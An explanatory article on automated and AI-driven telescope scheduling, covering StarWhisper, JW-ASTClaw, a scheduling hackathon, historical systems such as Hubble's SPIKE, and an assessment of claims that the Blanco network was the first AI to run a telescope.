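StarWhisper took less than a minute to plan one telescope's night, a task that took a doctoral student 60 to 90 minutes. Its plans covered 2,500 to 3,000 galaxies across the ten telescopes, compared with 2,000 to 2,500 for the student's, and contained no accidental repeats. These gains are useful, but they come from the planning tool, which didn't need a language model to start it. The plans covered less total sky than plans made by hand. The tool spaces its targets to suit the telescope with the smallest field of view, so the telescopes with wider views photograph overlapping areas.

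### From an image to a follow-up

As each image arrives, a separate chain of programs corrects it for the camera's defects, works out where the telescope was pointing and measures the brightness of the stars. It then subtracts an older image of the same galaxy, as Rubin's software does. A small neural network separates real changes from flaws, and it classified 99.12 percent of its validation images correctly. If that rate held for 3,000 galaxies imaged once each in a night, the network would make about 26 mistakes. Very few galaxies have a new supernova on any given night, so nearly all the mistakes would be false alarms, and someone still has to look at the candidates.

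The system then uses the language model again to write a message about the candidate, suggest further observations and recommend reporting the object if the model can't find an earlier report. The system also puts galaxies with new objects back on the next night's list. To take a spectrum, the team sends a proposal to the 2.16-metre telescope at Xinglong Observatory, where people carry out the observation by hand because StarWhisper isn't connected to that telescope.

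Wang and colleagues list nine objects that the survey detected between October 2024 and January 2025. Other surveys had reported most of them first. The survey detected the five from early October about a day after the public reports on average, and three later ones within hours. The team credits StarWhisper with the improvement, but at the beginning the team had only enough people to run two or three telescopes, so using more telescopes later may explain part of it. The first object the team identified through the system itself was a star that had flared up.

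The observers also tested how reliably the agent used its tools. They cycled through six common requests for 7,620 rounds, with the commands for starting and stopping observations disabled as a precaution. The agent called a tool in 4,194 rounds, and about 71 percent of the calls succeeded. The tools for making a plan and looking one up always worked. Those for adding new objects and controlling the telescopes worked 60 to 70 percent of the time, and the one for loading a plan onto a telescope worked only about 30 percent.

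Wang and colleagues mainly blame slow network connections for the failures, so the failures are poor evidence against the language model, but they still matter for running a telescope. Suppose that following up a new object takes three calls, to view it, add it and load the revised plan, and that these succeed 65, 65 and 30 percent of the time. If the failures were independent, all three calls would work the first time in about 13 percent of cases. Five independent attempts at loading would raise that step's chance of success to 83 percent, but an hour-long network fault would make all five fail.

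StarWhisper can't repair equipment either, so somebody has to fix a frozen focuser or a loose cable. At the sites away from Xinglong, the telescopes stand in small domes on villagers' rooftops, and the residents open and close the domes by hand. When it rains, the agent can stop the exposures, but a resident has to close the dome.

### Eight supernova candidates

Wang and colleagues built the system with SiTian in mind. SiTian, also called GOTTA, is a planned network that would begin with 60 one-metre telescopes and photograph more than 10,000 square degrees of sky every half hour. They estimate that it would need more than 200 observing staff without this kind of automation.

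On 18 September 2026, China's National Astronomical Observatories announced that the agent framework was now running on two SiTian test instruments, which 中国科学报's *AI天文学家来了* (2026) describes as an array of three 30-centimetre telescopes and a one-metre prototype at Xinglong. The agents had picked out eight candidates for supernovae at a very early stage. 陆's *AI“仰望星空” 从算数据走向参与观测* (2026) reports that two of the candidates triggered further observations when the weather allowed, and 胡's *国家天文台“星语望远镜”让AI化身“观星助手”* (2026) adds that the telescopes completed them.

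Catching supernovae early is valuable because the first hours of light carry information about the star that exploded. But the reported objects are candidates, and none of the reports gives the number that turned out to be supernovae, the number of false alarms or the telescopes' response times. The language model probably didn't find the candidates by itself. According to 中国科学报, a separate model trained on changes in brightness over time picks candidates out of other surveys' public data, and another forecasts the local weather from cloud, wind and humidity. The agent uses their results and the state of the telescope to draw up a plan.

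Some of the coverage also mixes up what the agent did in a simulator with what it did at the telescopes. *千问协助国家天文台打造科研级望远镜仿真系统* (崔, 2026) describes the agent completing the whole cycle, from checking conditions to verifying its plan, inside a simulated telescope that the team uses for practice. The published results from real telescopes are the eight candidates and the two follow-ups.

### A solar telescope with three advisers

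In *JW-ASTClaw*, Tong, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a larger part in the decisions. Their telescope, at Ganyu on China's east coast, maps the Sun's magnetic field and watches for flares, sudden bursts of radiation that can disrupt satellites and radio. A rule-based program had run the telescope for two and a half years. It recognised only clear and cloudy skies, and could not detect a flare and change the observations in response.

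The new system has three layers:

- The perception layer consists of three agents, which check the quality of the images, watch for clouds and look for active regions, the magnetically disturbed areas where flares occur.
- The decision layer is a language model, MiniMax M2.7, which receives the three agents' advice and chooses what to observe.
- The execution layer turns that choice into commands for the telescope's seven subsystems.

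Conventional image analysis takes the measurements in the perception layer. The cloud agent, for example, takes a picture of the whole sky and examines an inner area around the Sun and a ring surrounding it. If clouds darken more than 60 percent of the inner area, the Sun counts as blocked. If they darken less than 20 percent of it but more than 40 percent of the ring ahead of the Sun, cloud counts as approaching. A language model then turns the measurements into advice with a confidence score.

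The central model is there to settle conflicts between the agents' reports. The cloud agent might report approaching cloud, which is a reason to pause, while the flare agent reports a region likely to erupt, which is a reason to observe faster. In Tong and colleagues' example, the model switches to rapid flare observations and sets them to pause automatically when the cloud arrives. A programmer could write a rule for that case, but the number of combinations grows quickly as wind, image quality and visiting scientists' requests are added.

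The perception agents also keep a memory of past advice, with a weight w for each entry. If the central model accepts a piece of advice, w rises by 0.1 × (1 − w), and if it rejects the advice, w falls to 0.85 × w. An entry at 0.5 would rise to 0.55 or fall to 0.425. Advice that was wrong but convincing could therefore gain weight.

### What the tests on old data covered

Tong and colleagues deployed the system in April 2026 but validated it mostly by replaying archived data. On ten dates spread over four seasons, the cloud agent caught every case of cloud covering the Sun and raised no false alarms. On another ten dates, the flare agent found 102 active regions, compared with 100 on the list kept by NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency.

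A missed region on one day can cancel an extra one on another, so the totals can match even when the individual regions don't. The counts agreed exactly on four of the ten dates. For those four, the team compared the positions of 12 regions and found an average offset of about 81 arcseconds, or 8 percent of the Sun's radius. This is the distance between the two lists' positions for the same regions, not a measure of how accurately the telescope points. Much of the offset probably comes from different definitions of a region's centre, and it is small enough to show that the agent was finding the right regions.

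The tests of wind damage are weaker than they look, because a threshold usually performs well on the images used to set it. The team lowered its threshold for detecting shaken images from 12 to 9.5 after extending its data to more seasons, then reported good results at 9.5 on the same data.

All of these tests measure perception. Tong and colleagues don't compare the central model's decisions with those of the older program or an experienced observer, on the same day or in replay. They tested the rapid flare mode's exposures but report no flare that the system caught by itself. They do report that the system translated and executed every test command correctly, but don't say how many there were. This is the paper's best evidence for the language model itself, but it concerns understanding a request, which is easier than deciding what to observe.

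### Limits that hold whether or not the model is right

A language model can produce a wrong command that looks sensible, so Tong and colleagues put six layers of protection between the model and the hardware. The outer two restrict the form of the model's answers. The other four would work with any source of commands. The older control program checks each command against physical limits, each subsystem checks its own settings, electronic circuits cut off excessive voltage or current, and mechanical stops and thermal fuses protect the moving parts.

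This is a good design because the inner layers don't depend on the model's honesty or skill. A command to move beyond the telescope's range fails whether it came from a faulty model, a tired observer or a typing mistake.

If the system fails to connect to the language model three times in a row, it is designed to switch to a smaller model on a local computer. If that fails too, the older rule-based program takes over, and after that a person. A connection that repeatedly failed twice and then succeeded would never trigger the switch.

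The safety layers don't guarantee Tong and colleagues' conclusion that the system can never become less capable than the rule-based program it falls back on. A command to point at a quiet part of the Sun during a flare would pass every check, because it breaks none of the physical limits that protect the instrument. The telescope would then miss a flare that the older schedule might have caught. Protecting the observations as well would require comparing the system's choices with what the rule-based program would have done.

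The tests also used a different model from the one planned for operation. The team reached MiniMax M2.7 over a controlled internet connection, but it wants to run the telescope on an isolated network, with a local model, Qwen3.6-27B, making the decisions. It hasn't yet measured how well Qwen3.6-27B does the job.

### A contest with 102 teams

Neither of these systems was compared with a numerical scheduler under the same conditions. A contest in October 2026 came closer to such a comparison, though only in simulation. *The Agentic Observer Hackathon* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how 102 teams built programs to run an imaginary survey of stars, galaxies and quasars (the very bright centres of some distant galaxies). The organisers ranked the programs on four campaigns that the teams had not seen, each lasting 128 to 214 nights and containing about 30,000 targets.

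At each step, a program could take an exposure, wait, report a fault or stop. For each exposure, it chose where to point, which targets to observe together, how long to expose and which of three labels best described the conditions. Weather, earthquakes, instrument faults, urgent requests and lost data interrupted the plan.

The score was

S = ΣC − 50 × N − 200 × (1 − J) + R

ΣC is the total value of each target's best exposure, N is the number of required targets left unfinished, J measures how evenly the program covered the sky, and R contains the rewards and penalties for urgent requests and fault reports. About 5 percent of the targets were required. A target's value is its scientific weight multiplied by the depth reached, up to a maximum of 1, with a bonus of 6 to 20 percent for the correct label.

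The weights and typical exposure times in one of the campaigns show what a program had to balance. These figures assume standard conditions and leave out the bonus:

| Target | Weight | Seconds to full depth | Points per 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.30 | 112 | 2.7 |
| Bright galaxy | 0.45 | 358 | 1.3 |
| Emission-line galaxy | 1.00 | 815 | 1.2 |
| Luminous red galaxy | 1.00 | 1,289 | 0.8 |
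| Quasar | 1.70 | 2,446 | 0.7 |

Quasars have the highest weight but yield points most slowly. For a required quasar, though, reaching half depth is enough to finish it and avoid the 50-point penalty. That takes about 1,220 seconds, a rate of more than 40 points per 1,000 seconds. One exposure also covers up to 100 targets, all for the same length of time, so finding a good compromise takes thousands of repeated calculations.

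The top six entries all chose exposures with human-written numerical planners, checked the language model's output in code and fell back on rules if it failed. The winner searched for the best immediate exposure and used a language model to choose between broad strategies. The runner-up used linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to estimate the value of observing time through the season. If an hour in a certain week is worth 100 points, the planner skips any exposure that would earn fewer points per hour. The third-placed team used a language model to extract facts from the written duty logs.

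The winner scored 33,576, about 24 percent more than the better of the organisers' two reference programs, which scored 27,101. Only 46 of the 102 teams beat that program, so adding a language model did not guarantee a good schedule.

The contest's rules favored mixed systems, so the winners' designs don't prove that such systems are best. Teams could win a prize only if they used a language model in at least two stages, so they had little reason to enter a purely numerical program. The time limit also discouraged teams from using a language model for each exposure. In a shorter practice campaign, one of the reference programs took about 26 exposures a night. At that rate, a 181-night campaign would have about 4,700 exposures, and the limit of 30 minutes per run would allow less than 0.4 seconds for each. A real telescope that takes an exposure every two minutes would leave plenty of time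 for a model that needs five seconds.

### What did access to a language model add?

The organisers then ran the 27 highest-ranked systems on new tasks, both with a language model and with access to it blocked. Each setting had only one run, so small differences mean little.

In one task, a duty log in three languages mixed announcements of guide camera failures with rumours, corrections and unrelated messages. Reporting every fault on time was worth about 98,000 points more than reporting none. Programs that searched the log for the wording of earlier tasks failed almost completely, because the wording had changed. With access to a model, three systems correctly reported 69 to 86 faults, compared with at most four without it, and scored 64,000 to 72,000 points more.

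The median gain was only about 3,400 points, however. The top six systems scored 26,000 or more without a language model, because the faults cut the camera's efficiency so severely that numerical methods could detect them from the exposures without using the log.

Two harder tasks made the written notices more important. In one, maintenance work lowered the light reaching the detector by 15 percent for half an hour, and harmless self-tests had the same effect. A system could tell them apart only by using the notices. Reading the notices correctly was worth about 8,700 points, but the median gain from model access was about 400. In the other task, engineers revised, postponed and withdrew their notices. Reading them correctly was worth about 8,900 points, but systems with model access scored about 100 points lower at the median.

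So language models helped most of these systems very little in the tasks where reading mattered most. The teams had designed their systems before seeing this kind of notice, and a model can help only if the surrounding program passes it the right text and acts on the answer. A team that expected such notices could probably do much better.

The practice campaign, which one reference program ran without a language model, offers a hint of this. The program finished 434 of 435 required targets but took eight days to report an instrument fault, partly because an earthquake had already lowered the efficiency and made the new loss harder to recognise. A clear note from an engineer, and a program able to read it, could have prevented most of that delay.

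### When the scientific priorities changed

The organisers also changed the survey itself. They compared each new ranking with the original by rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Moving the survey to a monsoon climate gave 0.85, and a larger survey with more disruptions gave 0.87. Changing the scientific priorities gave only 0.38.

That last task more than doubled the share of required targets and raised the penalty for missing one from 50 points to 250. In a catalogue of 30,000 targets, a program's maximum loss on required targets would rise from 75,000 points to over 750,000. The task also changed the weights of the target classes and deducted points for every false fault report. The systems received all these settings at the start and had a language model available, yet many that had led the original ranking fell behind.

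A language model can easily read a new priority, but the planner must then act on it. A planner with a hand-tuned preference for quick, easy targets may keep choosing them despite the new priority. Choosing a reward for the Blanco telescope poses a similar problem, because a program can be excellent at one version of the survey's goals and mediocre at another.

The simulation leaves out some of what makes real scheduling hard. Slewing and reading out the camera take no time, so a program can jump across the sky after every exposure without penalty. The Blanco network's main weakness, its tendency to avoid long slews, would therefore have quite a different effect in the simulation. The simulation also counts only the best single exposure of each target, whereas DES built up depth from many short visits.

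### Which jobs suit which program?

The evidence for dividing the work between language models and numerical programs comes from very different settings:

| Job | Better suited | Evidence | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing fields and exposure times | Numerical planner | The leading contest entries | Simulation |
| Turning a request into commands | Language model | JW-ASTClaw's test commands | Solar telescope |
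| Reading notices in changing wording | Language model, with mixed results | The contest's duty logs | Simulation |
| Noticing a large loss of light | Numerical method | Contest entries without model access | Simulation |
| Finding new objects in images | Image-processing programs | StarWhisper's detections | Night sky |

Choosing the next field means comparing thousands of options on the same few quantities. A numerical program can do this quickly, the same way each time, and in a form that people can check. A language model is more useful where the information comes as text and nobody can list the possibilities in advance. For example, an agent that read the alerts and prepared a request for approval might have shortened Rubin's delay over the gravitational-wave signal S251112cm, but nobody has yet shown this on a real alert.

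Requests written in words can be ambiguous. Rubin wasted filter changes on comet 3I/ATLAS because the instructions allowed two different orders of exposures. JW-ASTClaw returns an error if it can't interpret a command, but a command with two reasonable meanings might produce no error. Showing the astronomer the finished list of exposures before the telescope moves, as StarWhisper does, is an easy way to catch a misreading.

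A language model can also help before the night begins by writing the numerical programs. 崔 reports that Alibaba's Qwen software helped the Chinese team build its telescope simulator in three days for less than 1,000 yuan (about $140), a job that would previously have taken a supplier about three months and cost tens of thousands of yuan. An astronomer could have a planner written in the same way, test it on recorded nights and then let it choose the exposures without calling a language model.

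## Was it the first AI to run a telescope?

The answer depends on the wording of the claim, which varied between the newspapers, the university and the research paper.

The broadest version of the claim appeared in headlines. On iXBT, Darth Sahara announced that AI had planned a telescope's work by itself for the first time. *AI Takes the controls* (Sandle, 2026) called the Blanco the first "self-driving" telescope. Drlica-Wagner had also called it "self-driving", but hadn't claimed it was the first. Terranova and colleagues had already used the phrase in the title of their 2023 paper on simulated scheduling.

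In its press release, Northwestern University made the narrower claim that this was the first AI system to plan and adapt observations on a national facility. "National facility" excludes amateur and private telescopes, and "adapt" excludes programs that fix the whole night's plan in advance.

The paper is narrower still. Hur and colleagues claim the first "real-world, real-time deployment of a learned autonomous scheduler", and they limit the claim to national observatories that are "leadership-class". Nearly every word excludes an earlier system:

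| Words in the claim | What they exclude |
|---|---|
| Real-world | Schedulers tested only in simulation, such as ROARS |
| Real-time | Programs that plan days or weeks ahead, such as the Carruthers spacecraft's |
| Learned | Programs with written rules, such as obstac |
| Autonomous | Systems whose plans people approve first, such as StarWhisper |
| Scheduler | Trained programs with other jobs, such as correcting a telescope's aim |
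| Leadership-class national observatory | Smaller or less prominent telescopes |

"Leadership-class" is a term from American supercomputing for the most powerful machines open to researchers. It has no agreed meaning for telescopes, and the paper doesn't define it.

### Telescopes that chose their own stars

Automatic telescopes are more than a century old. According to Genet's *History of Robotic and Remotely Operated Telescopes*, the astronomer David Todd photographed a solar eclipse in May 1900 with a cluster of cameras that ran through a fixed sequence, controlled partly by pieces of a pedal organ. Around 1965, a small telescope at the University of Wisconsin could work for three or four nights without human input, using a computer with 4,096 words of memory.

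Russell Genet and Louis Boyd made automated observing routine in the 1980s. Boyd's 10-inch telescope, in a backyard in Phoenix, Arizona, first ran automatically for a full night on 13 October 1983. It found stars, centred them and measured their brightness through three filters. Each sequence took about 11 minutes, so the telescope could complete about 50 in a winter night.

By 1987, Genet and Boyd had several telescopes working unattended on Mount Hopkins in Arizona. Astronomers gave each telescope a list of stars with priorities and conditions, such as whether a star could be observed with the Moon up. The telescope's computer then picked the next target by rules such as "first to set in the west" and "nearest the meridian". The Dark Energy Survey's scheduler, obstac, later used the same two ideas.

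Genet calls this a quasi "artificial intelligence" approach, limited by slow computers with little memory. Genet had helped to build the telescopes and wrote this decades later, so hindsight may have influenced the label. The date is better supported, since *An intimate relation with two automatic telescopes for almost nine years*, by the main scientific users of the Phoenix telescope, also puts its first night in October 1983. Whether or not they count as AI, these telescopes were choosing their own targets almost forty years before the Blanco run.

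People still had to manage the lists. Each telescope had a principal astronomer, who collected users' requests and settled conflicts between them. In the 1990s, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center developed a program called the Associate Principal Astronomer to take over part of this job. It used search methods from AI research to build schedules for telescopes like Genet and Boyd's.

### A neural network for Hubble

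By 1990, Hans-Martin Adorf and Mark Johnston had built a neural network to help plan observations on the Hubble Space Telescope.

Hubble needed a schedule for 10,000 to 30,000 observations a year. *Minimizing Conflicts* (Minton, Johnston and colleagues, 1992) reports that the first scheduling program, written by conventional methods, would have taken more than three weeks to schedule one week of observations. A system called SPIKE, built around Adorf and Johnston's network, took over the long-term scheduling, assigning about a year's worth of exposures to time segments several days long.

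The network had one artificial neuron for each possible pairing of an exposure with a segment. Switching a neuron on assigned that exposure to that segment. If two assignments broke a rule together, a negative connection between their neurons made it harder for both to stay on. Each exposure also had a "guard" neuron that switched on one of the exposure's other neurons if they were all off. The program repeatedly flipped the neurons whose states were most inconsistent with their inputs, until every neuron was consistent.

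This neural network's connections came directly from the rules of the scheduling problem, without any training on past schedules. The Blanco neural network learned its policy by fitting its weights to 63,824 examples.

Minton and colleagues wanted to know why Adorf and Johnston's network worked so well. They concluded that being a neural network had little to do with its success, and reduced its method to one short procedure, called min-conflicts, which takes an item that breaks a rule and moves it to where it breaks the fewest rules.

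Suppose that exposure A must come before exposure B, and that B and C can't share a segment. The program starts with A in segment 2 and both B and C in segment 1, which breaks both rules. It picks B and counts the broken rules for each place B could go:

| Segment for B | A before B? | B apart from C? | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | 2 |
| 2 | No | Yes | 1 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | 0 |

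The program moves B to segment 3, and the schedule is finished. With thousands of exposures, one move often creates a new conflict, so it has to repeat this many times and can get stuck.

Minton, Johnston and colleagues first presented the approach at an artificial intelligence conference, in *Solving Large-Scale Constraint-Satisfaction and Scheduling Problems Using a Heuristic Repair Method* (1990). Their standard test was to place n queens on an n × n chessboard so that none attacks another. The network had solved boards with up to 1,024 queens, which took about 11 minutes. The min-conflicts program solved a board with a million queens in under four minutes. It needed only about 50 repairs whatever the size of the board, partly because it started from a layout that was already nearly right.

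On test data for Hubble, the rule did as well as the network and ran about ten times faster, though some of the speedup came from using a different programming language. SPIKE's developers added the rule to the system.

They also called the work AI at the time. The programme for AAAI's 1992 Stanford symposium, *Practical Approaches to Scheduling and Planning*, lists a talk by Johnston titled "Spike: AI Scheduling for Hubble Space Telescope", about the telescope's first 18 months in orbit. However, SPIKE made a long-term plan that separate software turned into detailed commands, and it didn't choose the next exposure in real time.

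### Schedules by calculation

Later observatories automated more of the night's work. SkyMapper, a survey telescope in Australia, normally runs without people. *SkyMapper Southern Survey* (2024) describes a program that starts each afternoon and controls the telescope until after dawn. The program weights each available field by its hour angle, its place in a sequence and its priority.

Other observatories search for the best complete schedule instead of ranking one choice at a time. Las Cumbres Observatory, which has telescopes around the world, does this with integer programming. Each possible assignment of a request to a telescope and a time gets a variable x, which is 1 if the schedule includes it and 0 if it doesn't. The program then looks for the values that maximise

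total value = Σ (value of the assignment × x)

while making sure that no telescope has two jobs at once and no request gets more than one slot.

Suppose request A is worth 10 points now and 9 in an hour, while request B is worth 8 now and nothing in an hour, because its target will have set. A program that takes the best immediate observation does A first and gets 10 points, while an optimiser does B first and gets 17.

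The Zwicky Transient Facility, a survey camera at Palomar Observatory in California, also uses optimisation to plan its observations. According to Zhang and colleagues, the group behind ROARS, it assigns fields to blocks of time to limit filter changes and control how often it photographs each field. Neither it nor Las Cumbres needs to train a policy to do this. Las Cumbres can also recalculate its schedule when a site closes or an urgent request arrives, so adapting to changing conditions doesn't require learning.

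Large telescopes were slower to automate. *A telescope control and scheduling system for the Gravitational-wave Optical Transient Observer* (2020) noted that people still tended to operate the larger facilities, although many of these were partly automated. *Converting the ANU 2.3 telescope to fully automated operation* (2024) describes a 2.3-metre Australian telescope as the largest optical telescope converted to fully autonomous operation.

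The Australian telescope's records show that human observers favoured targets in the west in the five years before the conversion. The automatic scheduler spent more time near the meridian and in the east, where high-priority targets were rising. On simulated nights, the Blanco network drifted towards fields that were setting, much as the human observers had, but it did so because it copied obstac imperfectly. Within six months of the conversion, demand for moonless time on the Australian telescope rose to three times what was available, mainly because observing had become much easier.

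### A supernova that no person checked

In October 2023, Northwestern University announced another astronomical first. *First supernova detected, confirmed, classified and shared by AI* describes a search by a program called the Bright Transient Survey Bot, or BTSbot, that ran from the first image to the public report without human involvement. Over the previous six years, people had spent about 2,200 hours inspecting and classifying candidates, or about an hour a day.

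Several programs shared the work, and each made a different decision:

- The Zwicky camera's scheduler chose which fields to photograph, as it did every night. BTSbot had no part in this.
- BTSbot, a trained neural network, examined the changes found in those images and decided which were probably bright supernovae.
- For a promising candidate, it requested a spectrum from a second robotic telescope at Palomar, whose own software fitted the observation into the night.
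- Another trained program classified the supernova from its spectrum, and the system published the result.

BTSbot therefore decided what a telescope should observe but not when. It mainly had to judge whether one object was worth observing, whereas a scheduler has to compare that object with everything else on the list and account for the Moon's position and the time the telescope needs to move.

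Still, a trained network made a decision about expensive telescope time without human approval, nearly three years before the Blanco run. Northwestern's two announcements are consistent, because one is about a search for supernovae and the other is about scheduling a telescope. But a reader who saw only the 2026 headlines could easily think that no AI had sent a telescope to a target before.

### Trained schedulers before June 2026

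Hur and colleagues cite seven papers on machine learning for scheduling observations. At least two describe a trained policy that planned real ones.

The closest known rival to the Blanco network is the program that Cao, Hu and colleagues tested at Muztaga and reported in August 2025, which was also a learned scheduler for ground-based telescopes. If it settled each night's list in advance, it wouldn't meet the "real-time" condition in the Blanco paper's claim. Otherwise, that claim depends on the Blanco telescope's size and status.

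The other is the Carruthers spacecraft's scheduler, in use since the launch in September 2025. Zhang, Craig and Waldrop claim that, to their knowledge, no large NASA mission had used deep reinforcement learning as its default scheduler before. It plans weeks ahead but can respond to changes. In a rehearsal before launch, a planned manoeuvre shifted by three days, which spoiled the schedule, and the team had twelve hours to replace it. They changed one setting, and the program retrained and produced a new schedule in about six hours. Six hours is fast for a spacecraft but far too slow for a telescope that takes an exposure every two minutes.

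Hur and colleagues argue that no earlier study combined a large set of possible actions, a long survey, real-time feedback and repeated use on the sky. Their project does aim to combine all four, but their published run lasted half a night, so the project hasn't yet shown that a trained network can handle a long survey or improve over repeated runs.

Another system, JW-ASTClaw, uses a language model. Its developers deployed it in April 2026, before the June run on the Blanco telescope, though perhaps not before the spring run that the press release mentions. But the language model had not been trained specifically to schedule a telescope.

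None of these systems is a trained scheduler working in real time on a telescope as large as the Blanco. An unpublished one could exist, because observatories don't always write papers about their scheduling software.

### The main systems side by side

In the table, a "written" policy uses rules or weights that people set. An "optimised" schedule comes from a search for the plan with the best score or the fewest broken rules. A "learned" policy comes from training on examples or rewards. The years show when each system was in use or when its developers reported it.

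| Year | Telescope or system | What it decided automatically | Type of policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Genet and Boyd's telescopes, Arizona | Next star to measure | Written |
| 1990–92 | SPIKE, Hubble | Time segment for each exposure | Optimised, at first with an untrained neural network |
| 2013 | obstac, Blanco | Next field and filter | Written |
| 2014 | SkyMapper, Australia | Next field | Written |
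| 2014 | Las Cumbres network | Telescope and time for each request | Optimised |
| 2018 | Zwicky Transient Facility | Fields for each block of time | Optimised |
| 2022 | Feature Based Scheduler, Rubin | Next field and filter | Written |
| 2023 | BTSbot, Palomar | Which candidates deserve a spectrum | Learned |
| 2024 | StarWhisper, ten amateur telescopes | Each telescope's list for the night | Written, started by a language model |
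| 2025 | Muztaga, China | Schedule of targets | Learned from rewards |
| 2025 | Carruthers spacecraft | Plan for the coming weeks | Learned from rewards |
| April 2026 | JW-ASTClaw, solar telescope | What to observe | Language model |
| June 2026 | Blanco network | Next field and filter | Learned from obstac's records |

### How much of each claim holds?

The headline claim that the Blanco system was the first AI to run a telescope is false. Computers were choosing telescopes' targets in the 1980s, and SPIKE's developers called their Hubble scheduler AI by 1992. The claim is also false if AI means a neural network, which Hubble's planners had by 1990, or a program that learned to schedule, since the Muztaga and Carruthers programs came earlier. Calling the telescope "self-driving" weakens the claim further, because the term applies equally well to a telescope that follows written rules.

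Whether the press release's version of the claim is true depends on what counts as AI. It is false if a rule-based scheduler counts, because obstac planned and adapted observations on the Blanco telescope from 2013. Many researchers would count such a scheduler as AI. Naghib and colleagues listed "artificial intelligence" among the keywords of their paper on the Feature Based Scheduler, whose weights people can set by hand.

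Australia's ASKAP radio telescope, run by the national science agency, also complicates the claim to be first. *Australian Square Kilometre Array Pathfinder* (2021) set out a plan for a tool that would check the state of the telescope and its surroundings, then choose the next observation. In August 2025, Moss, Haskins and colleagues reported in *The transformative and critical role of autonomous science operations*, based on their work on ASKAP and a planned American array, that operations can be highly autonomous with "a relatively low level of AI". That suggests ASKAP was already doing much of what the release describes, with little AI.

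If AI means a trained network, the release's claim is easier to defend, but the Carruthers spacecraft still counts against it. The spacecraft belongs to NASA, and its trained scheduler plans real observations and can revise the plan. The claim holds only if "national facility" means a shared observatory on the ground, or if "adapted" means adapted during the night. Northwestern probably meant both, but most readers wouldn't know that.

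The paper's claim is probably true, but the achievement is smaller than it sounds, because obstac had already shown that a program could choose the Blanco telescope's exposures in real time. Unlike obstac, the 2026 system used a policy that came from training, but the Muztaga program had already done this on less prominent telescopes.
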